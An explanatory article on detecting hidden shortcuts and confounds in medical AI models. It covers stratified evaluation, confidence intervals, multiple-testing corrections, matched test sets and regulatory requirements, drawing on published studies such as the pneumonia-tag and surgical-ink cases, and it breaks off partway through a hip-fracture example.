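# Detecting unknown shortcuts in AI models by stratified evaluation and confound probing

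## Shortcuts, confounds and why an ordinary test misses them

Developers train a machine-learning model on labeled examples, such as chest X-rays marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, but it does not specify which part of the image the label is about. If some other feature of the images is correlated with the label, the model can use that feature instead. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a cue, which is irrelevant to the intended task, and it works only while the cue accompanies the right answer.

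*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across the field. Image classifiers that seemed to recognise cows failed when the cow stood on a beach, because they had relied on grass. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff place in the frame, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Some researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after an early twentieth-century German horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to small changes in its questioner's face and posture.

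### Confounds and spurious correlations

In model testing, a confound is a variable that is associated with both the input and the label in the data, and that a model can use in place of the intended evidence. The hospital is a confound in the pneumonia case. Statisticians who study causation use the word more strictly, to mean a common cause of two things. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that most machine-learning papers ignore the stricter meaning, and that some use "confounder" for the shortcut itself.

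The same survey defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and any input feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A feature can match the label perfectly and still be spurious, because relevance depends on what the model is meant to do. In the survey's running example, the task is to sort pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds by the look of the bird, so the water in the background is a spurious cue. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage would be spurious.

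Spurious correlations come from two sources. Some exist in the world, and Steinmann and colleagues call these world-induced. Waterbirds, for example, do spend more time near water, so even a perfect sample would show that correlation. Others are sampling-induced, meaning they exist because of how someone gathered the data. This would be the case if every waterbird picture in a dataset carried a photographer's signature and no landbird picture did. The pneumonia case has elements of both, since hospitals do differ in how many of their patients are ill, but the dataset's compilers determined the mix of hospitals. The origin matters to an evaluator because a sampling-induced correlation will usually disappear in pictures from a different source, while a world-induced one may well remain.

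A model may rely on a spurious cue even when the relevant one is present, often because it is easier to learn. The spurious cue may also be less noisy than the real evidence. For example, a metal token looks the same on every film, while the appearance of early pneumonia varies.

### A hospital tag and a score of 90%

Developers usually check a model on an ordinary test set of held-out examples drawn at random from the same source as the training data. Suppose such a set holds 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from people with a disease, and some of the images carry a hospital's tag.

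| | Tag | No tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Healthy | 50 | 450 | 500 |

A model that has learned nothing about lungs and outputs "diseased" whenever it detects the tag would get 900 of the 1,000 images right, an accuracy of 90%. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, would also be 90% (450 of 500), as would its specificity, the share of healthy cases it labels healthy.

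Most models output a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as "diseased", and this choice affects both sensitivity and specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For the tag-reading model, only the diseased image has the tag in 81% of such pairs, and another 18% are ties, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

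None of these figures looks suspicious, because a model that based its predictions on the lungs and misclassified one in ten diseased cases and one in ten healthy cases would have the same accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

A larger test from the same source would not expose the shortcut. Increasing the sample from 1,000 images to 100,000 shrinks the margin of error around 90% from just under two percentage points to just under 0.2, but this only gives a more precise estimate of the tag rule's accuracy at that source, which really is 90%. The extra images include confirmations of the rule and exceptions to it in the same proportion as before.

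The images that break the correlation between tag and disease expose the shortcut. The tag-reading model gets all 100 of them wrong (the 50 untagged diseased images and the 50 tagged healthy ones), but a single overall score hides this. A stronger correlation would make the shortcut harder to detect. If the tag appeared on all 500 diseased images and on no healthy one, the tag-reading model would score 100%, and no way of sorting those images could distinguish it from a model that read lungs perfectly.

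Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in a toy dataset where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned where the objects were. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no number of extra pictures of the same kind could distinguish between them.

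They also tell a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences of colour, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. This is an anecdote, based on a colleague's recollection from the early 1990s, but it shows the difficulty, because any number of extra trials in the same painted maze would have confirmed the wrong conclusion.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets have this problem, because their biases are systematic and do not average out. Researchers still habitually test on random splits. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists this practice among the causes of undetected shortcuts, since a random split puts the same biases into the training and test sets.

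### Many models, one score

The tag-reading model and the lung-reading model are both solutions to the same training problem, and the test gives no reason to prefer either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in general terms. A pipeline is the whole procedure that produces a model (the data, the architecture, the training algorithm and the final check). R(f) is the expected error of a model f on data from the training source. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally low R(f). The set of these models is F*. An ordinary test estimates R(f), which is nearly the same for every model in F*, so a good result confirms that the returned model is in F* but doesn't show which one it is.

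Their simplest illustration uses a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. An epidemic with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, as does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both fit the early data equally well. But the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%. Which forecast a fitting program returns depends on something as arbitrary as its starting value for D.

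In deep learning, the arbitrary choice can be as small as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks differing only in their seed relied on shortcuts to quite different degrees. The problem persists in medical imaging. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show how much this variation between training runs increases the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

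Underspecification does leave some hope, because F* may contain a model that uses the right evidence. A developer who can find that model loses no test accuracy by using it.

### When the shortcut raises the score

Sometimes no such model exists, because the cue carries information that the intended evidence lacks. In a variant of the X-ray example, the lungs settle the diagnosis in 80% of cases and leave the other 20% open. A model that uses only the lungs, and guesses when they are unclear, scores 80 + 10 = 90%. A model that uses the tag in the unclear cases instead of guessing scores 80 + 18 = 98%, provided the tag is as reliable in those cases as elsewhere. The ordinary test therefore gives the higher score to the model with the shortcut. At a hospital where the tag has no relation to disease, that model loses its eight-point advantage. Where the relation is reversed, it scores 82%, lower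 than the model that uses only the lungs.

D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, to distinguish it from underspecification. In their example, doctors often draw in ink on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous. The doctors' judgement may rest on things the photograph does not show, so the ink can improve a prediction beyond what the lesion's appearance allows. The model with the best possible test score would therefore have to use the ink. In practice, the model is supposed to help doctors make that judgement, so the ink may not be there when the model is used.

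*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) measured how ink on the skin affects the diagnoses of a network trained on more than 120,000 images and already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) without ink, then marked the skin with a surgical marker and photographed them again. They also cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

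| | Unmarked | Marked | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The network raised false alarms on 17 moles without ink and 58 with it. Because the lesions were the same, the ink is by far the most likely explanation for the increase. The results for the cropped images are harder to interpret. The network did better on them than on the unmarked images, which never had ink, so cropping must have changed something other than the ink.

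An evaluator who looked only at AUC and sensitivity could have missed the problem. The AUC fell only slightly, probably because ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and left their order mostly intact, but many moles crossed the fixed threshold. Sensitivity rose because the network caught one more of the 23 melanomas. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. The experiment establishes that the network responds to ink. D'Amour and colleagues also interpret the case as one in which ink had once improved the network's test score, which is plausible but not something the experiment establishes.

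### Recorded, visible, invisible

Winkler and colleagues knew what to suspect. An unknown confound is one that the evaluator does not suspect, and there are degrees of this.

A confound may be in the records without anyone having recognized it as one. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, which include blood test results, the time of day of each test, and the other tests ordered with it. Most patients have the relevant test in the morning as part of a routine panel, while patients who need closer watching have extra ones at other hours. The timing therefore reflects the staff's concern as well as the state of the kidneys. Anyone with the database could check how far a model depends on timing, if they had a reason to or routinely checked every variable.

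Ink and metal tags are usually harder to test for than recorded variables. No column in the database lists them, so an evaluator cannot sort the images by them, but a person who looks through enough images can notice them. Differences in performance between such unlabelled subgroups are called hidden stratification. Marking which images contain ink takes work, but evaluators can then treat it like any other recorded variable.

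Other cues are neither in the records nor open to inspection. Geirhos and colleagues mention that classifiers exploit high-frequency patterns, which are very fine variations from pixel to pixel. People can hardly see these patterns, so looking at the images or asking a radiologist will not help much. An evaluator has to infer such a cue from the model's behaviour, and may know that a shortcut exists without being able to name it.

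### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues use the term stress test for an evaluation that examines model behavior the ordinary test does not check, and they describe three kinds. A stratified evaluation splits the test set by the values of a chosen feature and measures performance separately on each part. A shifted evaluation measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as images from a new type of camera. A contrastive evaluation modifies individual inputs, for example by drawing ink on a lesion, and checks whether the output changes when it should not. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, a 2025 study of prostate cancer prediction, still describes the same three kinds.

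All of these methods start with the evaluator choosing a feature to split by, a shift to introduce or an edit to make, but an unknown confound is one that nobody has thought to choose. For recorded variables, a computer can easily get around this by splitting the results by every column in the database, including those that nobody suspects.

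## Reporting results by subgroup and acquisition condition

In stratified evaluation, the evaluator splits the test set into parts called strata. When the strata are groups of people, fairness researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. The arithmetic is easy, but Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that the design involves many choices, some of which influence the results and therefore the conclusions. An evaluator has to choose the variables, the metrics and the decision threshold, and then do the harder work of judging whether a difference between strata is real and what caused it.

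### Choosing the variables

For a chest X-ray, the records may contain the patient's age and sex, the subtype of disease, the hospital, the scanner, the view (the direction the beam passed through the chest), the date, and the order priority (how urgently a doctor asked for the scan). Age, sex and subtype describe the patient. The others are acquisition conditions, which describe how, where, when and with what device staff took the image. Order priority does not affect what a diseased lung looks like, but it can predict disease because doctors tend to mark an order urgent when they are worried about the patient.

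Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, give a much longer list for pathology, where a scanner photographs thin slices of stained tissue. Slides differ in the patient (ethnicity, stage of disease), the tissue sample (torn edges, surgical ink), the preparation (uneven staining, air bubbles, fingerprints, pen marks), the scanner's focus and compression, and the person who supplied the label. A laboratory's database is unlikely to contain all of this information. The researchers advise developers to collect as much of it as they can from the start, because recovering it later is hard or impossible.

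A sensible first step, which doesn't require the model, is to tabulate every recorded variable against the label. Any variable that predicts the label is a possible confound, even if no one can explain the association. In the tag example, 90% of the tagged images show disease and only 10% of the untagged ones do, so the association would be obvious if the database recorded the tag. Variables that don't predict the label on their own are less suspicious, but the evaluator can't dismiss them, because two of them together may predict it.

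Dates and ages have to be grouped into bands, and the choice of boundaries matters. If a hospital replaced its scanner in March, splitting by calendar year puts images from both scanners in the same stratum and may obscure the difference between them.

### The tag example, stratified

The table splits the tag-reading model's results by tag and then by sex, on the assumption that women make up half of each of the four groups (diseased or not, with or without a tag).

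| | Diseased / healthy | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 500 / 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Tag | 450 / 50 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| No tag | 50 / 450 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Women | 250 / 250 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Men | 250 / 250 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

An evaluator who reported only accuracy would see 90% in every row. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the weights depend on prevalence, the share of cases in the stratum that are diseased:

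accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90% for the tagged images and 0.1 × 0% + 0.9 × 100% = 90% for the untagged ones. In each stratum, the model misclassifies every image in the rarer class, but this lowers accuracy by only 10 percentage points because that class makes up only 10% of the images.

Sensitivity and specificity show the problem immediately. The AUC is the same in both tag strata, but at 0.5 it is far below the overall AUC of 0.90. The overall AUC is high because most of the pairs it compares contain one tagged and one untagged image. Only 18% of the pairs come from within a single stratum, and on those the model does no better than chance. It is therefore worth comparing each stratum's AUC with the overall AUC as well as with the other strata.

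Another common check is calibration, which compares a model's scores with actual frequencies. Among cases with a score of 0.9, for example, about 90% should be diseased. A tag-reading model that outputs 0.9 for every tagged image and 0.1 for every untagged one is perfectly calibrated in both strata. Good calibration within each group is therefore no evidence against a shortcut.

No metric differs by sex, because the tag is equally common among women and men with the same disease status. An evaluator who split the results only by sex would have had no reason to suspect the tag.

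Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, found a milder version of this pattern in a trained network. They generated 2,002 synthetic brain scans and gave half of them a "disease", a small deformation in one region of the brain. They then added a second deformation, in a neighbouring region, to 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones. This second deformation is a planted shortcut, an artificial cue that researchers add to training data so that they know what an evaluation should find. They also trained the network on the same simulated brains without the cue, and averaged the results over five training runs.

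| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue planted, scans with the cue | 88.2% | 93.9% | 73.2% |
| Cue planted, scans without the cue | 87.2% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| No cue planted, same first group | 85.2% | 85.4% | 84.7% |
| No cue planted, same second group | 84.4% | 86.5% | 83.6% |

When the data contained the cue, accuracy differed by one point between the groups, while sensitivity differed by 20 points and specificity by 19. Without the cue, the differences almost vanished. Because the brains were otherwise identical, the cue must have caused the change. The network's overall accuracy was higher with the cue (87.7%) than without it (84.8%), so the network with the shortcut would have scored better on an ordinary test. The experiment used a single network architecture and data that were not modelled on any real group of patients, so the size of the effect may not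 carry over to real scans.

In both examples, the cue moves sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions because the model flags more people in the stratum that has the cue, whether or not they are ill. If one stratum instead had blurrier images, both figures would usually be lower in that stratum.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the decision threshold. Before looking at the strata, the evaluator should set the threshold to the value that will be used in deployment, and should apply it to every stratum unless the product will use several thresholds. Setting a separate threshold for each stratum can hide a shortcut that shifts all the scores in one direction. In the experiment with surgical skin markings, for example, a higher threshold for inked pictures would have removed many of the false alarms and hidden the network's response to ink.

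### How many cases a stratum needs

The specificity of 0% among tagged images was measured on only 50 images. Every figure in a stratified table needs a count and a confidence interval beside it, because another sample would give a somewhat different result. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). An accuracy of 90% has a margin of about 8 points on 50 cases and 2.6 points on 500, so using ten times as many cases shrinks the margin only by a factor of about three.

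Here *n* is the number of cases used to calculate the metric, which may be much smaller than the stratum. The tagged stratum has 500 images, but only the 50 healthy ones count towards specificity. A comparison between two strata also combines the errors of both. If two strata each have 50 cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the difference between their observed accuracies has a margin of nearly 12 points, so a gap of ten points could arise by chance.

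The formula fails at 0% and 100%, where it gives a margin of zero. Exact methods based on the binomial distribution avoid this. If a model gets 0 of 50 cases right, the exact 95% interval runs from 0% to 7%, so its accuracy is clearly poor. If it gets 6 of 6 right, the interval runs from 54% to 100%, so the perfect score is very weak evidence of high accuracy.

The cases also have to be independent. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) analysed the errors of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 snippets of speech from only 105 people. A system that does badly on one snippet from a speaker will probably do badly on that speaker's others. When the researchers treated every snippet as independent, they found an effect specific to the combination of race and sex, beyond their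 separate effects. When they averaged the errors for each speaker first, they could no longer detect the combined effect, though the separate ones remained. The same problem arises in medicine when a test set contains several scans of one patient, or many small tiles from one slide.

All of these intervals treat the model as fixed. Retraining it with a new random seed adds variation that adding test cases cannot remove. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* raises the possibility that this variation matters more for subgroups than for overall scores, but its simulations did not test the idea. Stanley and colleagues' results offer some support. In a version of their experiment with the cue further from the diseased region, they evaluated five training runs on the same test images. The standard deviation across runs was 0.7 points for overall accuracy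 and 4.8 points for the false-positive rate among scans with the cue. Part of that difference must come from the small number of healthy scans with the cue (around 70), since a few changed outputs change the rate a lot.

### Testing many strata

An evaluator who splits the results by every recorded variable will run many tests, and some of them will produce false alarms. If there are no real differences and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The lowest accuracy in the table also tends to understate the model's true accuracy in that stratum. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 strata with 50 cases each, the lowest observed accuracy will typically be about 82%.

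The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference) is at most 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even when the tests are not independent. Stanley and colleagues applied the correction to their comparisons, with a corrected level of 0.5%. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. With 20 tests, a difference has to be about one and a half times as large as with a single test to count as significant.

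A less strict alternative is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most 5% × *k*/*m*, and flags the strata with the *k* smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the flagged strata will be false alarms. This suits a search for shortcuts fairly well, because missing a shortcut in a model that a hospital may use is worse than doing some follow-up work on a false alarm.

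Fresh data provide a better check than either correction. The evaluator can search freely in one sample and then collect new cases from the few strata that looked weak. A single test specified in advance needs no correction, and the new estimate is not biased by the fact that the stratum was picked as the worst of 20. Homeyer and colleagues recommend using a test set only once, on the finished model, because a set that has influenced development can no longer give a realistic estimate. Developers who find a weak stratum, retrain the model to fix it and measure it again on the same images break this rule.

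### Combinations and small cells

Splitting results by one variable at a time can miss a problem that appears only in combinations. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that gives a positive result only to black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, half of each race and half of each sex get a positive result, so splits by race alone or by sex alone look even. A shortcut could be hidden in the same way, for example if a model had learned that one make of scanner goes with disease at one hospital and with health at another.

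The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no variables define 180 two-way cells (such as "female and urgent") and 1,024 cells that specify all ten. Kearns and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could search such a family of groups without checking each one. They proved that finding a group in which a classifier violates a fairness criterion is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm looks for a rule of a given type that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for very simple rules, so an efficient algorithm that always finds such a group probably doesn't exist.

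The equivalence is also useful because standard learning methods often succeed in practice on problems that are hard in the worst case, and where they succeed they can serve as auditors. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression methods to look for unfairly treated groups in a dataset on crime in different communities, with groups defined by rules over 18 attributes. They also explain that an evaluator cannot demand equal performance in every possible group, because the cases a classifier got wrong are themselves a group, and its accuracy there is zero. The evaluator therefore has to define groups by their attributes, without reference to the results.

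Even if an algorithm can search all the combinations, many will contain very few people. Herlihy and colleagues started with a test set of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and 6 were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Race, age band and sex together made 32 groups, of which 8 had fewer than ten patients. Evaluators usually leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category, which may mix groups with quite different results.

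Herlihy and colleagues estimate performance in small groups by borrowing information from related ones. Let *Z*ₐ be the observed figure for group *a*, for example its accuracy, and let μₐ be the true value, which an evaluator would see with unlimited data. They assume that

μₐ = θ₀ + **θ** · **φ**ₐ

where **φ**ₐ is a list of the group's features. The list includes the group's race, age band and sex, an indicator for that exact combination, and averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits. The method chooses θ₀ and the weights **θ** to minimise

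Σₐ (θ₀ + **θ** · **φ**ₐ − *Z*ₐ)² / σₐ² + λ‖**θ**‖₁

The first term measures how far the estimates are from the observed figures. Dividing by σₐ², the variance of the observed figure, gives less influence to small groups, whose figures are noisier. The second term penalises large weights by adding up their absolute sizes. If λ is zero, the method returns the observed figures unchanged, and if λ is very large, it returns one average for everybody. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and checks it on the rest, selects a λ in between. The estimate for the six elderly Hispanic women then uses data from other women, other people over 80 and other Hispanic patients.

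The researchers tested the method on samples of 5,000 drawn from a pool of about 74,000 hospital admissions, using the full pool to calculate the true values. The regression estimates were substantially more accurate than the observed figures, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older techniques, the James–Stein estimator and empirical Bayes, gave similarly accurate estimates.

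This method can hide a shortcut that acts only in one small combination. It improves average accuracy by pulling estimates for unusual groups towards the values that their features predict, and such a shortcut would make its group unusual. An evaluator should therefore report the observed counts next to the regression estimates.

Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in the false-negative rate (the share of patients who needed extra care but whom the model missed). Because the intervals were so wide, they concluded that the sample was too small, not that the model treated the groups equally. To support a claim of equality, an evaluator needs an interval that contains only differences too small to matter.

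### Gaps without shortcuts

A performance gap between subgroups can be real without being caused by a shortcut. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider the best possible model, one that outputs the true probability of the label given its input. They examine several ways in which subgroups can differ and find that this model is not guaranteed to perform equally well across subgroups in any of them. More data or better training would not remove a gap that even this model would have.

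Differences in prevalence are one cause of gaps in results. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% at two hospitals. Its accuracy is 87.5% at the first, where half of the patients are ill, and 81.5% at the second, where a tenth are ill. The share of its positive results that are correct falls much further, from 83% to 35%, even though the model distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones equally well at both hospitals. Accuracy can therefore differ between hospitals when there is no shortcut, and it can also hide a shortcut.

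Sensitivity and specificity do not have this problem, but prevalence can affect them too. A model that can tell which group a patient belongs to will get the best average results by taking that group's prevalence into account, so it will flag more people where the disease is common. Stanley and colleagues trained separate networks for their two groups of brain scans, using the version without a planted cue. The network for the group where disease was more common had a sensitivity of 93.4% and a specificity of 74.4%, while the other network had 70.6% and 93.1%. These figures are close to the ones that the planted cue produced.

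This pattern indicates that group membership affects the output, but an evaluator still has to decide whether it should. Many doctors would accept a model that accounts for a disease being more common in older people, but few would want a diagnosis to depend on a metal token.

Some strata also contain harder cases. Suppose the lungs settle the diagnosis in 80% of cases at one hospital and in 50% at another, and that a model gets all of these right and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 90% at the first hospital and 75% at the second. Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to deal with such differences. The evaluator picks a control variable *V*, in this case whether the diagnosis is clear from the lungs, and calculates

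*T*ₐ = (performance in subgroup *a*) − (performance in the whole population, reweighted so that *V* has the same distribution as in subgroup *a*)

When the evaluator reweights the whole population so that half the cases are clear, the model's accuracy is 75%. This equals its accuracy at the second hospital, so *T* is zero and the mix of cases explains the gap. If the model had scored 68% at the second hospital, seven points would remain unexplained.

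Pfohl and colleagues applied this method to US census data. Differences in the input variables accounted for more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 than when a model predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

Controlling for the wrong variable can hide a shortcut. An evaluator who controlled for everything visible in an X-ray would find no unexplained gap in the tag-reading model, because it gives the same output to any two images with the same content. Pfohl and colleagues describe a general form of this problem. When the input is related to the label in the same way in every subgroup, a very poor model passes the comparison as easily as the best one, provided neither receives the subgroup as an input. When the subgroup is easy to recognise from the input, as hospitals were in the pneumonia case, controlling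 for the whole input can remove the gap even if the underlying relationships differ. The control variable should therefore describe a medical difference, such as severity, and exclude the suspected acquisition conditions.

Labels can also be less accurate in one stratum than in another. Suppose a model is right about 95% of patients at each of two hospitals, but the second hospital has mislabelled 10% of its images at random. The measured accuracy there is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and the nine-point gap comes entirely from the labels. Homeyer and colleagues recommend that several observers from different hospitals label the test images and that developers record any remaining disagreement.

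Finally, the way cases were selected for the dataset can distort results. If a hospital contributes only the healthy scans that its radiologists found easy to clear, the model's specificity at that hospital will appear high. Pfohl and colleagues show that when selection depends on both the label and the subgroup, even the best model for each subgroup in the dataset may give misleading probabilities in the wider population. The dataset doesn't reveal how cases were selected, so an evaluator has to find out from the hospitals.

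### Shortcuts without gaps

Equal results across strata are also weak evidence that a model has no shortcut. The cue may be unrelated to the chosen variable, as with the tag and sex, or equally useful in every stratum. If ten hospitals all attach a tag to most of their sicker patients, a split by hospital shows equally good results at all ten, and the model fails only when a hospital changes its practice or a new hospital starts using the model.

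Harder cases can also hide a shortcut's effect on accuracy. Suppose again that a model gets every clear case right. At one hospital, the lungs show the answer clearly in 80% of cases, and the model guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 90%. At a second hospital, only 60% of cases are clear. Guessing on the rest would give an accuracy of 80%, but a tag there allows the model to get three-quarters of the unclear cases right. Its accuracy is then 60 + 30 = 90%, so the comparison shows no difference between the hospitals even though the model relies on a shortcut at the second.

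A very strong confound may make some metrics impossible to compute within a stratum. If the tag matches the disease perfectly, the tagged stratum has no healthy patients, so its specificity is undefined, and AUC is undefined in both strata. The evaluator should report these cells as empty rather than omit them, because they identify a variable that the model could have used but the evaluator could not test. The remedy is to collect the missing cases or build a test set in which the variable does not predict the label.

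### What regulators ask for

After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first AI software for pathology in 2021, it set out requirements for similar products that include stratified results. As Homeyer and colleagues describe the requirements, the test data should cover several sites, scanners and operators, and developers should divide the data into relevant subsets, for example by patient demographics, medical characteristics and scanning equipment, to measure performance on each. The product's labelling should also state limitations of the dataset, such as too few cases from certain subsets.

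For AI-enabled devices in general, the main document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The agency issued it on January 7, 2025, as a draft for comment, and its recommendations are not binding. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* includes the final version on its B-list, which is for guidance the agency will publish as resources permit, rather than on its A-list of priorities.

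Regulation of generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper sets no current requirements, and the agency is accepting comments until October 19, 2026. One proposal in the paper is a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors are trained, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

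Before the European Union adopted its AI Act, Homeyer and colleagues compared American and European rules for pathology software. The EU's regulation on diagnostic devices had no specific requirements for test datasets, and the proposed AI Act listed general qualities, such as being relevant and representative. The researchers judged the American rules much more specific, but found that neither set of rules made clear how developers could meet the requirements or how anyone could verify that they had.

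They also found that developers had tested many FDA-approved AI devices at only a small number of sites, and that recent pathology studies typically used thousands of slides but fewer than five sites and fewer than five types of scanner. With thousands of slides, the interval for each site can be narrow. But four sites are a very small sample of hospitals, so even a complete table of their results gives little indication of how the model will perform at a fifth.

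## Matched test sets, new sites and retrained models

A stratified table works well for one to three variables. But a hospital may record a dozen variables that predict disease, and splitting by all of them would leave most cells empty. Matching handles many variables together. The evaluator keeps the same model but chooses healthy test cases that resemble the diseased ones on every recorded variable. In this matched test set, those variables no longer predict the label, so a model that relied on them should do worse.

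### How matching works

1. List the recorded variables that staff know when they take the image. Leave out anything they record later, such as how long a radiologist took to report on it, because the diagnosis may have influenced it.
2. Measure how much each healthy case differs from each diseased one. A common measure, Gower's dissimilarity, scores every variable from 0 to 1 and takes the average. Categories such as the scanner score 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't, while numbers such as age score the difference divided by the full range in the data.
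3. Pair each diseased case with the most similar healthy case that is still unused, and discard the healthy cases left over.
4. Check that the listed variables no longer predict the label.
5. Measure the model's performance on the matched set, and also on a random sample with the same number of diseased and healthy cases. The random sample shows how much of any change comes from the smaller size or the different prevalence.

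For the fourth step, the evaluator can train a classifier on the recorded variables alone. In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, researchers ran this kind of check by trying to predict heart attacks from the recording machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. If the classifier does well before matching and no better than chance afterwards, the matching has worked.

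In the tag example, 450 of the 500 diseased images carry the tag, but only 50 of the healthy ones do. Since only 50 diseased images lack the tag, the evaluator keeps 50 images for each of the four combinations of tag and disease and discards the rest. The tag-reading model gets 100 of these 200 images right, so its accuracy drops from 90% to 50%. The lung-reading model stays at about 90%.

Most real models probably fall in between. A model that reads the lungs correctly in clear cases and uses the tag only in the unclear 20% would drop from 98% to 90%, the score it would get by guessing in the unclear cases.

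### Hip fractures in New York

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. About 3% of the images had a reported fracture.

The researchers first asked what else a network could detect in the images. A network pretrained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and simple classifiers used these to predict 20 variables, one at a time. The variables were fracture, five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about hospital processes, such as the scanner, the department and the date. All 20 classifiers did better than chance. The classifier that distinguished the two most common scanner models had an AUC of 1.00. The classifier for order priority did about as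 well (0.79) as the one for fracture (0.78).

Of the 19 other variables, 15 were associated with fracture, so the fracture classifier could have used many of them as substitutes. To test whether it did, Badgeley and colleagues matched the test set on more and more variables. Every set contained 207 fractures.

| Test set | X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Random sample of healthy cases | 416 | 0.77 |
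| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital-process variables | 411 | 0.52 |

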